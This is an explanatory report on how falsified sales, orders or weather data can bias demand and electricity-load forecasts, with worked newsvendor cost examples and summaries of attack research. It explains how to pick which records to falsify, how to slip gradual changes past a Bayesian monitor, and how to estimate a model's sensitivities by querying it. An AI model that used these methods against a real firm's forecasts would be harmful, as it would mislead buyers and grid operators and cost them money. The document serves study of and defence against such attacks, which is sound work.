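# Manipulated Demand Forecasts: How False Inputs Inflate Predictions and What Over-Ordering Costs

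## How a demand forecast becomes an order, and what a biased one costs

Demand forecasting means estimating how much of a product or service customers will want over a coming period. Shops use these estimates to order stock, manufacturers to plan production runs, and electricity companies to plan power plants. A demand forecaster is a statistical or machine-learning model that estimates demand from past demand and other data. Someone who controls part of that data can push the estimate up or down, and whoever acts on it then buys, makes or builds the wrong amount.

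A saboteur might inflate a competitor's forecast to make it fill its warehouse with goods nobody will buy. A customer who expects a shortage might overstate its needs so that the supplier sets more aside for it. The evidence divides in roughly the same way. Security researchers have attacked forecasting models, mostly in simulations on recorded data, but a successful simulation doesn't show that anyone has tried the attack on a real firm. The cases from real markets mostly involve buyers and customers who misreported their own demand without tampering with a model.

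### What goes into a forecast, and who can alter it

Demand forecasts rely mainly on past sales. In the VN2 Inventory Planning Challenge, a competition built on grocery data, contestants received three years of weekly sales for 599 store-product pairs, a flag showing whether each item was in stock, and basic descriptions of the stores and products. The winning model, described in *One Global Model, Many Behaviors* (Szabłowski, 2026), used recent sales, moving averages and seasonal patterns derived from these records, along with the week of the year. Other retail forecasters use more data, such as the oil prices, store locations and holidays in the grocery dataset of *Business Metric-Aware Forecasting for Inventory Management* (Zhou, Arık and Wang, 2023). Firms may also include their own prices and planned promotions, the weather forecast, and forecasts from large customers.

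Different people can alter each of these inputs. Staff with access to the sales database can edit it, and outsiders can change it by placing orders and then cancelling them or returning the goods. The firm's commercial staff enter prices and promotions, though a supplier who pays for a promotion often influences its expected size. Weather data comes from an outside feed, which its publisher or an intruder on the connection could alter. Customers' forecasts are the easiest input to manipulate because the customers write them.

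Less obvious fields, such as the out-of-stock flag, can also distort a forecast. Szabłowski's model discards the sales figures for weeks when an item was out of stock, because they understate demand. About 43 percent of the weekly observations in the VN2 data show zero sales, but only 10.6 percent carry the out-of-stock flag. Someone who could set that flag on weeks when an item was in stock but didn't sell would remove genuine zeros from the history and raise the average without inventing any sales.

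### Kinds of manipulation and of access

Input manipulation means altering the data that a trained forecasting model uses to make a prediction. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), calls this evasion in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Training-data poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker inserts or modifies some of the records used to fit the model and so biases the model itself. The two overlap in forecasting because many firms refit their models as new sales come in. A false sale entered today distorts today's prediction and becomes part of the training data at the next refit.

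Customers can report false demand without breaking into any system, by submitting an order, request or forecast through the normal channel for more than they intend or need to buy. This is called phantom demand. It can reach a forecasting model by either route, or reach a human planner with no model involved.

Experiments usually set a perturbation budget, a limit on how much the attacker may change the data. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) limits both the share of time steps altered and the size of the change at each step. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) lets the attacker change each value by at most 10 percent of its original size, so a week with no sales has to stay at zero. A customer placing phantom orders is limited only by what the supplier will believe.

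An untargeted attack only tries to make the forecast wrong, and the error may fall in either direction. A targeted attack aims for a chosen value or direction. Zhang and colleagues build their targets by transforming the clean forecast:

target = a × clean forecast + c

Here c can vary over time. Setting a to 1.2 and c to zero makes the target forecast 20 percent too high throughout, while steadily increasing c makes the target drift slowly upward. Anyone who wants a buyer to over-order needs a targeted attack, and studies that report only a rise in average error don't show whether such an attack would succeed.

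Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals and, by NIST's definition, its training data and settings. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. A grey-box attacker knows something in between, such as the type of model but not its fitted parameters. NIST treats white-box attacks as a worst-case test and black-box attacks as the most practical. A customer can pad an order without even black-box access, knowing only that bigger requests tend to bring bigger deliveries.

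### The newsvendor order

The newsvendor model describes the simplest version of the buyer's decision, in which the buyer places a single order before knowing demand. It is named after a newspaper seller who decides in the morning how many copies to stock and whose unsold copies are worthless by evening. The mathematics seems to go back to 1888, when the economist Francis Edgeworth worked out how much cash a bank should hold to cover random withdrawals.

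The model has two prices in it. Overage cost, written o, is the loss on each unit ordered beyond actual demand. Underage cost, u, is the loss on each unit of demand that the order fails to cover, usually the missed profit. If the buyer orders Q units and demand turns out to be D, then

cost = o × max(Q − D, 0) + u × max(D − Q, 0)

and at most one of the two terms is above zero.

To find the best Q, consider the units one at a time. Let F(Q) be the probability that demand is no higher than Q. One more unit loses o if demand doesn't reach it, which happens with probability F(Q), and saves u if demand does, with probability 1 − F(Q). Adding units pays as long as u × (1 − F(Q)) is larger than o × F(Q). The best order, Q*, is the point where the two are equal, which rearranges to

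F(Q*) = u / (u + o)

So the buyer should order the quantity that covers demand with probability underage cost / (underage cost + overage cost), a ratio called the critical fractile. When the two costs are equal, that quantity is the median of demand.

Suppose demand follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Write z for (Q − μ)/σ, the distance of the order from the mean in standard deviations, and φ and Φ for the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal curve. The expected cost of any order is

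C(Q) = o(Q − μ) + (o + u)σ[φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))]

The square bracket multiplied by σ is the expected number of units short. At the best order the formula collapses to (o + u)σφ(z).

### A worked example

Suppose a shop buys an item for 10 and sells it for 16. Leftovers sell for 7 each in a clearance sale and cost 1 each to handle. Each missed sale therefore loses 6 (the underage cost) and each leftover loses 4 (the overage cost), so the critical fractile is 0.6. With mean demand of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, z is about 0.253 and the best order is about 105. Even that order has an expected cost of about 77, because nobody knows demand in advance.

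If someone inflates the forecast mean while real demand and the forecast spread stay the same, the shop still applies the correct ordering rule, but to a mean that is too high.

| Forecast mean | Order | Expected cost | Increase | Expected cost of one further unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (clean) | 105 | 77 | none | 0.00 |
| 110 | 115 | 86 | 12% | 1.74 |
| 120 | 125 | 110 | 43% | 2.95 |
| 150 | 155 | 220 | 185% | 3.97 |

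Small biases add little cost because the cost curve is flat at its lowest point. Close to the best order, the extra cost is roughly 0.097 times the square of the forecast shift. The first ten surplus units add about 9 in total, less than 1 each. Between forecasts of 120 and 150, each added unit costs about 3.7. Beyond 150, each one costs nearly the full overage cost of 4, because demand is almost never that high.

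Whether a given percentage of inflation is small depends on how much demand varies. In the example, 10 percent is half a standard deviation. If demand were steadier, with a standard deviation of 5, the same 10 percent would be two standard deviations and would raise the expected cost from 19 to 45. The same percentage of inflation therefore adds more cost for a predictable product than for an erratic one, even though buyers have more reason to trust the predictable product's forecast.

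Assuming an unchanged spread also understates how much the buyer would over-order. In Szabłowski's ordering rule, the safety buffer is proportional to the square root of the forecast, so inflating the forecast by 50 percent would also increase the buffer by about 22 percent.

### Perishable goods, storable goods and critical parts

The cost of the same inflation depends on how much the buyer loses on each leftover unit and each unit it is short. The table below keeps the mean at 100 and the standard deviation at 20 and changes only those two losses.

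| Type of good | Overage | Underage | Best order | Cost, clean forecast | Cost, +20% | Cost, +50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 4 | 6 | 105 | 77 | 110 | 220 |
| Perishable, thin margin | 5 | 2 | 89 | 48 | 74 | 195 |
| Storable | 1.2 | 6 | 119 | 36 | 49 | 83 |
| Critical part | 4 | 96 | 135 | 172 | 222 | 340 |

For a perishable product with a thin margin, such as fresh food, the best order is smaller than average demand, and inflating the forecast by half quadruples the expected cost.

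Storable goods look much safer because a leftover unit can still be sold the next week, and the overage cost is only the cost of keeping it until then. VN2 charged 1.0 for each lost sale and 0.2 for each unit left at the end of a week, which gives a critical fractile of 0.833 and a buffer of 0.967 standard deviations. The storable row uses the same five-to-one ratio. Excess stock from a single inflated forecast also tends to be corrected, because the next order is the target stock minus whatever is already on the way or on the shelf.

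Long delivery times multiply the effect of a persistent bias. VN2 orders took two weeks to arrive. Szabłowski's rule used the forecasts for the first two weeks to estimate how much stock would be left, then used the third week's forecast to set the target. If all three forecasts are 10 units too high, the order rises by about 30 units, provided the projected stock doesn't run out first. The effect is larger in *Accuracy Is Not Service* (Chin, Cheng and Gunawan, 2026), which studies a spare-parts operator. It models a six-month delivery time and monthly reviews, so each unit of monthly bias adds seven units to the target stock. The firm pays to hold the surplus every month until someone corrects the forecast.

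Where a shortage is very expensive, as with a part that keeps a machine running, the clean order already covers 96 percent of outcomes, so nearly every additional unit is surplus. Inflating the forecast by half adds 168 to the expected cost, compared with 143 in the worked example. The proportional increase is smaller, because the clean cost was already high. A forecast 20 percent too low costs much more than one 20 percent too high (322 against 222). Planners in such a business therefore have good reason to prefer a high forecast, which probably makes them more likely to accept an inflated one.

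### What excess stock costs

An overage figure combines several expenses. The firm pays for storage (space, handling and insurance) and for transport when it moves surplus to another warehouse or back to a supplier. It marks goods down to clear them and pays to dispose of what it can't sell. The cash spent on the stock also isn't available for anything else. Overstocking truck parts ties up capital and leads to scrapping when parts become obsolete, according to *Bridging Forecast Accuracy and Inventory KPIs* (Fukuhara, Alabdallah and colleagues, 2026). The paper's cost simulator includes holding, ordering and transport costs, as well as the shortage costs of rush orders and penalties for poor service.

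In the newsvendor model, every surplus unit costs the same, but in practice the cost per unit can rise with the size of the surplus. The first ten surplus cases may fit at the back of the shop, while the two-hundredth needs rented space, and clearing 500 units usually takes a deeper discount than clearing 50. The model therefore probably underestimates the cost of large over-orders.

Zhou and colleagues add a charge for orders that swing from one period to the next, because the swings disrupt suppliers and can grow as they pass up the supply chain (the bullwhip effect). Under this charge, a manipulation that pushed forecasts up one week and down the next would cost money even if the errors averaged to zero.

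### Forecast error and money lost

Forecasting studies usually report an average error, such as the mean absolute error or the root-mean-square error, which squares each miss before averaging so that large misses weigh more. Both measures give the same score to a forecast that is 20 units too high and one that is 20 units too low, although the critical-part example shows that the consequences can be very different. Several recent studies have instead scored forecasters by what happens to the stock.

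On ordinary retail sales, ranking forecasts by error and by cost gives mostly the same result. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Marik, Saha and Chatterjee (2026) ran seven forecasters on food sales from Walmart stores in California and calculated the newsvendor cost of each. The neural networks had the lowest errors and the lowest costs, and the crudest method, repeating yesterday's sales, came last on both. The model with the lowest root-mean-square error was cheapest when a shortage cost twice as much as a surplus unit, but a slightly less accurate one was cheaper at five and ten times. The test covered one department over 28 days. It also set each order equal to the forecast, with no safety buffer, although at a five-to-one ratio the newsvendor rule calls for ordering enough to cover demand with probability 0.83. Without that buffer, forecasts that err on the high side have an advantage when shortages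 cost more than surpluses.

When demand is sporadic, a more accurate forecast doesn't always lead to lower costs. Fukuhara and colleagues simulated three years of truck-part failures in 48 scenarios and found two machine-learning models with the same mean absolute error, 0.43, but total costs of 820,000 and 750,000. Croston's method, a 1972 technique that forecasts the size of demands and the gaps between them separately, had a higher error, 0.52, but the lowest total cost, 740,000. *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand* (2026) reports that, on spare-parts data, the method with the worst forecast score had the lowest cost at cost ratios of 1 to 9 and 1 to 19.

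A forecasting model can also be biased on purpose. Zhou and colleagues trained models directly on inventory cost instead of squared error, which cut total cost by 54.0 percent in the most favourable setting. The models tended to forecast too low when holding stock was expensive relative to running out, and too high when running out was more expensive. The gains were largest when the two costs were far apart and mostly disappeared when they were equal. An unmanipulated forecast may therefore be biased, so the damage from manipulation has to be measured against the forecast the firm would otherwise have used. Manipulation that moves that forecast closer to average demand can still cost money.

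Chin and colleagues give the clearest evidence that more accurate forecasts can lead to worse service. They compared 38 forecasting methods by replaying 20,330 real orders for spare parts, counting an order as served only if every item in it was available. More accurate methods tended to result in worse service, with a correlation of −0.555 between accuracy rank and service rank. About 70 percent of the monthly demand figures in that trade are zero. The most accurate methods tended to predict too little in total, while those that kept predicting some demand through idle months built up a safety stock by accident. Part of the effect comes from applying one ordering rule to every method. When the researchers gave each method its own cost-minimising buffer, the correlation weakened to −0.278 and was no longer statistically significant. On Walmart data, with a simpler item-by-item measure of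 service, the correlation was a positive 0.359, which fits what Marik and colleagues found.

Chin and colleagues also ran a test that closely resembles a successful inflation attack, although it had a different purpose. They multiplied the forecasts of TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model, for 500 parts by factors from 0.5 to 2. When the forecasts were doubled, stock fully met demand in an average of 72% of the months that had any, up from 64%. A manager who watched only that figure would have seen an improvement, but the value of the stock also rose to 3.1 times its original level.

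## Faked sales records and a supermarket's weekend order

Chin and colleagues inflated their forecasts by multiplying the finished numbers. A real attacker would more likely have to falsify the input data, and the damage would then depend on how far each false record moves the forecast. For the simplest forecasting models, anyone who knows the model can calculate that shift exactly.

### How false sales move an autoregressive forecast

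An autoregressive model predicts the next value in a series as a weighted sum of the most recent values. In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models*, Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2016) worked out how an attacker could best pull such a model's forecasts toward a chosen target. Despite the title, their attack is input manipulation, because it does not change the model's weights.

Suppose a shop forecasts its daily sales with this rule:

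next day = 0.6 × last day + 0.3 × the day before

The shop sold 40 units on Monday and 50 on Tuesday, so its forecast for Wednesday is 0.6 × 50 + 0.3 × 40 = 42. To forecast Thursday, it applies the same rule using 42 as Wednesday's sales, and it forecasts Friday the same way. Now someone adds 5 false units to Monday's sales record and 5 to Tuesday's.

| | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
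| Clean forecast | 42.00 | 40.20 | 36.72 |
| Forecast with false sales | 46.50 | 44.40 | 40.59 |
| Forecast shift | 4.50 | 4.20 | 3.87 |

The real sales contribute the same amount to both forecasts, so subtracting one forecast from the other leaves only the effect of the false units. The same rule applies to these units as to real sales, so Wednesday's shift is 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.5, and Thursday's is 0.6 × 4.5 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.2. The shift is linear in the false units, so adding ten on each day instead of five would double every number in the bottom row, whether the shop really sold 50 units or 500.

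Linearity also means that the effects of false units on different days add up, so an attacker can compare the days. Ten false units raise the three forecasts by a total of 18.36 units if they are all added to Tuesday, 6.78 if they are all added to Monday, and 12.57 if they are split evenly between the two. Because the shift fades slowly, the evenly split units add about 25 units over a full week of forecasts. A shop that orders a week's stock at a time would therefore over-order by more than the number of sales the attacker invented.

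### Choosing the best alteration

In Alfeld and colleagues' model, the attacker minimises the sum of the altered forecast's distance from the target and the effort of altering the data, within a budget. Standard optimisation software can solve the problem when the distance is a squared error. The researchers base their budgets on imagined attackers. Someone who controls a network of hijacked computers can send a website only a limited number of fake visits a day and can't remove the real ones. A paper mill could run heaters to raise its recorded electricity use, but would have to pay for the power.

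An attacker can't reach some targets, however large the budget. Under the shop's two-day rule, setting Wednesday's forecast to 50 and Thursday's to 60 fixes Friday's at 0.6 × 60 + 0.3 × 50 = 51.

Alfeld and colleagues tested the method on 2014 prices of US natural gas futures, with a model that uses the last five days' prices to forecast the next ten. One attacker wanted price spikes on the fifth and tenth days, and another wanted dips. Both could only increase past values, and only by a small total amount. The first attacker came very close to the best forecast the model could produce for that target. The second produced the later dip but mostly missed the earlier one. An attacker who can only increase past values may therefore still be able to lower a forecast, provided the model has some negative weights, but the same limit can let an attacker get much closer to the target in one direction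 than in the other.

The 2016 attack assumes that the attacker knows the model's weights and sees all the recent values before altering any of them. The first assumption is easier to meet than it looks, because an attacker can solve for the weights of a simple autoregressive model using several consecutive forecasts, a recent sales figure or two, and the number of past days the model uses. The second is realistic for an employee rewriting old records, but not for an outsider who has to place today's fake orders before tomorrow's sales are known.

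*Optimal Attack against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment* (Chen and Zhu, 2019) removes the second assumption. Its attacker acts one step at a time and changes the quantity itself, so each intervention carries over into later values. An attack's score is the total of the squared misses from the target plus a penalty for the size of the interventions. In one simulated series, the score was 133.9 with no attack and 11.5 for an attacker who planned ahead. An attacker who optimised only the next step scored 1,492, far worse than doing nothing, because its early interventions caused swings that it then had to counteract.

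They also simulated an attacker who knew neither the forecasting model nor how the series behaved. This attacker watched for 17 steps, estimated both, and then began to interfere. After a few erratic steps, the forecasts settled near the target. The average score, where lower is better for the attacker, was 4.20, compared with 1.43 for an attacker with full knowledge. The attack still worked without that knowledge, although the series was simple and had little noise.

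### Checking one day's figure

Verifying a single day's figure can do a lot to protect a forecast, because some days affect it much more than others. In *Explicit Defense Actions Against Test-Set Attacks*, Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2017) fitted five-day autoregressive models to ten futures markets and calculated the worst loss an attacker could cause in each. Preventing the attacker from falsifying the best day to verify cut that loss by between 78 and 97 percent. The loss is a squared error, so the shift in the forecast shrank by less, roughly 53 to 83 percent.

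The most recent day was the best one to check in all ten markets. The same would be true of the shop, where verifying Tuesday's sales would leave the attacker able to fake only Monday's, which affect the forecast less. But the most recent day was the best choice in only about 49 percent of the 10,000 random models the researchers generated. Verifying one day probably also helps less when a forecaster uses months of sales, since the attacker can still fake many other days.

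### Attacking the decision

An attacker usually distorts a forecast to influence what the victim does. In *Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models*, Naveiro (2021) has the attacker choose the decision they want the victim to make, then look for false data that would make it look best to the victim. The paper's models are Bayesian, which here means that they produce a probability for every possible level of demand and update those probabilities with each new observation.

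In the first experiment, an advertising firm must decide whether to place an advertisement on a web page. The advertisement costs 100 and brings in 0.95 for each visitor who sees it, so the firm needs about 105 visitors to break even. The firm forecasts about 80 visitors for the period in question, which is 50 periods ahead. The advertisement would return about 76, so the firm should turn it down. An attacker then adds a small number of fake visits in each of the last 20 periods before the decision. The forecast rises above 105, and the firm pays 100 for an advertisement that should still return only about 76.

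The firm loses the full 24 as soon as the shift is large enough to change its decision. A shift of 20 visitors would have cost nothing, because the firm would still have declined, and a shift of 60 would have cost no more than a shift of 26. Because the decision is yes or no, the attacker only has to push the forecast just past the break-even point.

The long forecasting horizon also increases the effect of false data. In the shop example, the effect of false sales fades because the rule pulls the forecasts back down. The advertising firm's model instead extends a trend into the future, so false data that add half a visit per period to the trend will add roughly 25 visits to a forecast 50 periods ahead.

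### The supermarket's order

In the second experiment, a supermarket uses 70 days of sales of one product to decide how much to stock for the following weekend, Friday to Sunday. Its model includes a trend and a weekly pattern. Choosing the order is a newsvendor decision. On the clean data, the best order is 136 units.

The attacker can falsify the last three weeks of sales and wants the supermarket to order too little. With the false data, the best order falls from 136 to 116. The paper equates its goal of a cut of at least 20 percent with an order of 116 or less, but an order of 116 is a cut of about 15 percent. A 20 percent cut would have meant an order of 108 or less. The attack still met Naveiro's target of 116, but the stated percentage overstates the effect.

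This attack lowers the order, so the supermarket loses sales. The paper gives no unit prices, but the losses from the earlier worked example (4 for each leftover and 6 for each missed sale) allow a rough estimate. If weekend demand varies about as much as a random count with a mean of 133, the expected cost is about 45 with an order of 136 and about 106 with an order of 116. An upward attack of the same size, which Naveiro didn't test on the supermarket, would raise the order to 156 and the expected cost to about 93.

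An outsider's fake orders can only inflate a sales history. To make sales look lower than they were, an attacker needs enough access to delete or edit real records, or to stop them from arriving.

### The monitor and how it works

Earlier attacks counted as subtle if they changed the data only slightly. Naveiro argues that this is the wrong measure, because a firm can't see how much someone changed its data, only whether new data fit its forecasts. In both experiments the victim runs a statistical monitor that checks this fit, and the attacker tries to get the desired decision without triggering the monitor.

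The monitor goes back to work such as West and Harrison (1986), in *Monitoring and adaptation in Bayesian forecasting models*, which aimed to reject outliers and adapt models to abrupt changes. It compares the forecasting model with a vaguer alternative. In the version that Chen, Irie and colleagues (2016), in *Scalable Bayesian Modeling, Monitoring and Analysis of Dynamic Network Flow Data*, applied to traffic on the Fox News website, the alternative has the same average forecast but a wider spread. For each new observation the monitor calculates a Bayes factor:

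H = probability of the observation under the model / probability under the alternative

H is above 1 when an observation is close to the forecast, because the model concentrates its probability there, and below 1 when the observation is surprising.

Single observations may each be only slightly surprising, so the monitor also multiplies recent Bayes factors together:

V today = H today × (V yesterday or 1, whichever is smaller)

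V accumulates evidence against the model from day to day, and the cap at 1 prevents a long run of good forecasts from hiding a new problem. The monitor raises an alarm when V falls below a threshold, for which Chen and colleagues give 0.1 as an example.

Suppose a forecast is 80 units with a standard deviation of 8, and the alternative has a standard deviation of 16. An observation of 72, one standard deviation low, gives an H of 1.37, which slightly favours the model. An observation of 64 gives 0.45, and three misses of that size in a row bring V down to 0.09 and set off the alarm. An observation of 56 gives 0.07, which sets off the alarm by itself.

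### Why gradual changes pass

The monitor compares each recorded sales figure with the current forecast, which earlier false figures have already shifted. Suppose real sales stay at 80 units every weekend, and the model moves its forecast halfway toward each new figure. The attacker always records 8 units fewer than the forecast.

| Weekend | Forecast | Recorded sales | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 72 | 1.37 |
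| 2 | 76 | 68 | 1.37 |
| 3 | 72 | 64 | 1.37 |
| 4 | 68 | | |

The forecast has fallen by 15 percent, and every false figure looked normal when it arrived. The attacker removed 36 units in all. The minimum needed to reach the same forecast of 68 is 24 units, all removed from the third weekend, because the latest figure has the most influence. But that weekend would then show sales of 56 against a forecast of 80, which would trigger the alarm at once.

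Naveiro found the same pattern in the supermarket data. The attack that evaded the monitor lowered sales gradually over the three weekends before the decision. A second attack also brought the order down to 116, using the smallest change that could do so, as measured by the square root of the summed squared changes. However, it pushed V low enough to trigger the monitor. A perturbation budget can therefore be a poor measure of how easily a firm would notice an attack.

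The monitor that Naveiro tested lacks one rule found in the web-traffic version. Chen and colleagues also count how many observations in a row have contributed to a V below 1, and intervene when the count reaches a limit, for example four, even if V is still above the threshold. In the Fox News data, gradual drift within an hour triggered this rule twice. The rule might catch some slow attacks, but a careful attacker could try to keep V near or above 1, as in the example. The automatic response could also make things worse, because it loosens the model so that it adapts faster to recent data. That is sensible after a real change in traffic, but it also makes the model learn false sales faster unless someone checks where the data came from.

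In a more recent study, *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, Anand and Pappas (2026) also limited the attacker to what a detector would miss. They attacked a neural forecaster of one customer's electricity use, stopping each attack just before it would trigger an alarm. With the detector tuned to give four or five false alarms a month, the average error rose from about 46 to 225 kilowatts, even after they had retrained the model to resist such attacks. Lowering the detector's threshold would restrict the attacker further but produce more false alarms. These attacks only made the forecasts wrong, and the researchers left steering them to a chosen value, as Naveiro's attacker does, for future work.

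### What the attacker has to know

Naveiro calls the attacker very powerful and suggests it could be an insider at the victim's company. The attacker knows the forecasting model, the monitor, the victim's costs and prices, and every observation up to the moment of decision, so they can run a copy of the victim's system and test false histories on it. Naveiro's search starts from a history that produces the desired order, makes random changes, and keeps mainly those that make the history more normal by the monitor's measure. The search isn't guaranteed to find the best possible attack.

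Few outsiders would know this much, and an insider who did might find it easier to change the order itself. But an order for 116 units looks wrong when the recommended order is 136. Falsifying the sales records changes the recommendation itself to 116, which a manager would approve in good faith.

The attacker also plans all three weeks of false sales at once, already knowing the real sales for those weeks. Someone falsifying sales as they come in would have to guess sales for the coming weekends. Chen and Zhu's results suggest that this is manageable for simple models, but their attacker didn't have to evade a monitor. Naveiro reports one product and one weekend, so the experiment shows that such an attack can work, but not how often.

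*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) extends the approach to a broader class of Bayesian models and considers attacks that change the whole predicted distribution as well as attacks on a single prediction. If missed sales cost a supermarket more than leftovers, an attacker could raise its order by making demand look more uncertain, without changing the average forecast.

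### Fake orders and bots in real shops

A limited search found no documented case in which fake orders, bots holding goods in shopping carts or tampered sales feeds biased a forecasting system in use at a retailer. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because retailers have little reason to publicise a case and may never notice gradual falsification that looks like an ordinary change in demand.

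Cloudflare, an internet security company, describes bots that keep adding scarce products to shopping carts without buying them. Forrester's *Retailers, Don't Let Grinchy Bots Ruin Your Holiday Season* mentions bots that buy up a product's entire supply for resale. The operators want to resell the goods or stop others from buying them, so any effect on a forecast would be a side effect. CloudFilt's *Inventory Hoarding*, a page from a company that sells bot protection, claims that such bots corrupt demand data and make sales hard to forecast, but it gives no incidents or measurements.

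Bots that hold items in carts could raise or lower a forecast, depending on the data it uses. A forecast based on completed sales would be too low, because real customers couldn't buy the held items. If the system marked the product as out of stock, a model like Szabłowski's would avoid this error by discarding those days. A forecast that counts items added to carts as a sign of interest would be too high. Fake orders would also inflate a forecast if the retailer recorded each order when it arrived and didn't subtract it after the cancellation.

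Bots that hold goods in carts can leave a retailer with surplus stock even when its forecast was right. According to the trade publication Digital Commerce 360, by the time the retailer realises the goods were never sold, demand has subsided and it has to discount them heavily. The retailer then bears an overage cost on stock that real customers would have bought at full price.

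## Altered temperatures and electricity load forecasts

The attackers in the supermarket and advertising experiments had to falsify the demand record. Electricity forecasters also use weather forecasts from outside sources, because heating and cooling depend on the temperature. Someone who altered the weather data could shift the demand forecast without changing any record of past demand.

Grid operators forecast electricity demand, which engineers call load, a day ahead to decide which power stations to run. Early work on false data in load forecasting used random changes. Luo, Hong and Fang (2017), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Load Forecasting Models Under Data Integrity Attacks*, multiplied values in load records by random factors and compared the one-year-ahead forecasts of four kinds of model. Support vector regression, a machine-learning method, was the most robust, closely followed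 by ordinary linear regression. The false data weren't tailored to any particular model, and the paper measured only forecast error. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, chose each change for its effect on the forecast and then simulated what the wrong forecast would cost a power system.

### The Swiss experiment

The researchers used hourly loads for Switzerland from January 2015 to May 2017 and archived day-ahead weather forecasts for cities including Zurich, Basel and Lucerne. They trained three neural networks on 80 percent of the data and kept the rest for validation and testing. The feed-forward network takes in all the past hours at once, the recurrent network processes them in order, and the LSTM is a recurrent network built to retain information for longer. All three used past loads, temperatures, other weather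 indicators and the calendar. On unaltered data, their forecasts missed the actual load by 1.5 to 1.7 percent on average.

The attacker could change only the temperatures, each by no more than a set limit, and tried to push the forecast as high or as low as possible. The main results use limits of 1, 4 and 5 degrees Fahrenheit (about 0.6, 2.2 and 2.8 degrees Celsius).

### The gradient step

To choose the changes, the attacker needs to know how many megawatts the forecast gains or loses when each temperature alone rises by a degree. These sensitivities together make up the gradient. To push the forecast up, the attacker raises every input with a positive sensitivity by the full limit, ε, and lowers every input with a negative one by the same amount.

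Suppose a forecaster uses four temperatures and the limit is one degree.

| Temperature input | Sensitivity (megawatts per degree) | Change | Effect on forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich, latest hour | −50 | −1 | +50 |
| Zurich, hour before | +30 | +1 | +30 |
| Basel, latest hour | −40 | −1 | +40 |
| Basel, hour before | +20 | +1 | +20 |

The forecast rises by 140 megawatts. In general,

forecast shift ≈ ε × (sum of the absolute sensitivities)

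If the weather really were one degree colder in both cities at both hours, the positive and negative effects would partly cancel and the forecast would rise by only 40 megawatts. The attack is 3.5 times as effective because it combines temperature changes that would rarely occur together in real weather. Its effect also grows with each additional input. A forecaster that uses hourly temperatures for five cities over 24 hours has 120 temperature inputs. With an average sensitivity of only 4 megawatts per degree, changing each input by up to one degree would shift the forecast by as much as 480 megawatts.

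The formula is exact for a linear model, such as the shop's two-day sales rule. In a neural network, the sensitivities change with the inputs, so Chen and colleagues took several small steps, recalculating the sensitivities after each one and keeping the total change within the limit. This method doesn't guarantee the largest possible shift.

### Estimating sensitivities without the model

An attacker who can't see inside the forecaster can estimate how sensitive it is to changes in its inputs, for example by training a substitute model on similar historical data. The attacker then works out which changes work best on the substitute and applies them to the real forecaster. This relies on the two models responding alike, as models trained on similar data often do.

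The other is to query the real forecaster. The attacker raises one input by a small amount δ, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the two forecasts:

sensitivity ≈ (forecast at input + δ − forecast at input − δ) / 2δ

If raising a temperature by 0.1 degrees gives a forecast of 8,003 megawatts and lowering it by 0.1 gives 7,997, the sensitivity is 6 / 0.2, or 30 megawatts per degree. Each input takes two queries per step, so a model with 120 temperatures would take 240. A forecasting service could make estimating these sensitivities harder by limiting or logging queries.

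The paper describes both methods as black-box, but by NIST's definitions they are closer to grey-box because the attacker knows which type of network the operator uses. The researchers also gave the substitute an unusual advantage by training it on exactly the same records as the real forecaster. They acknowledge that fewer or different records could weaken the attack.

### How far the forecasts moved

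The table shows the average percentage error on clean data and with temperature changes of up to 4 degrees Fahrenheit.

| Forecaster | Clean data | Substitute model | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 1.68% | 12.72% | 13.09% |
| Recurrent network | 1.58% | 9.82% | 11.68% |
| LSTM | 1.51% | 9.04% | 11.87% |

Attacks that queried the model worked better than those that used the substitute in all three cases, and against the recurrent network they caused about as much error as a white-box attack.

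When limited to changing temperatures by 1 degree, the substitute-based attack moved the recurrent network's forecast by more than 500 megawatts in some hours. With a limit of 5 degrees, some errors exceeded 1,200 megawatts. Swiss load in the data mostly lies between 6,500 and 9,500 megawatts, so 500 megawatts is roughly 5 to 8 percent of load and 1,200 megawatts is roughly 13 to 18 percent. These errors come from the hours when the attack worked best, so they overstate its average effect.

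A 10 percent error, which might seem modest in a shop, is six or seven times the usual error of these forecasters. Operators keep only small reserves because load forecasts are normally accurate. As in the newsvendor example, the same percentage shift does more damage when demand is predictable.

### From an inflated forecast to generator costs

Chen and colleagues fed the false forecasts into a simulated power system with seven generators and a total capacity of 11,900 megawatts. The operator uses the day-ahead forecast to choose which generators to run, aiming for the lowest total cost of generation, start-ups and shutdowns. The schedule includes a reserve of 3 percent of the forecast and stays within limits on how quickly each generator can change its output. The next day, the operator divides the actual load among the generators already scheduled.

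When a forecast is inflated, the operator pays to start and run generators it doesn't need, and may end up using a more expensive combination of them. The generators don't produce surplus electricity, because their output follows the actual load. This overage cost rises in jumps. Suppose the cheapest generators can supply 8,000 megawatts and the load will peak at 7,500. With the reserve, the operator needs 7,725. If the forecast is 200 megawatts too high, the requirement rises to 7,931, which the same generators can still cover. If the forecast is 500 megawatts too high, the requirement rises to 8,240 and the operator has to start another generator.

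In the simulation, the system normally cost about $72,000 an hour to run. The researchers altered temperatures to inflate the forecasts over three weeks of test data. Small changes added little to the cost, mostly in start-up costs. Larger changes sometimes led to a completely different generator schedule, and on some days the extra cost was four to five times the normal hourly cost.

The attack added $290,000 to $360,000 to electricity costs on the worst days. The simulation adds up costs by the day, so the increase probably applies to a full day, which would normally cost about $1.7 million. If so, costs rose by 17 to 21 percent, not four- or fivefold. The dollar amounts depend on generator costs taken from a textbook and on a simulated grid with no limits on how much power its lines can carry.

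### Forecasts that are too low

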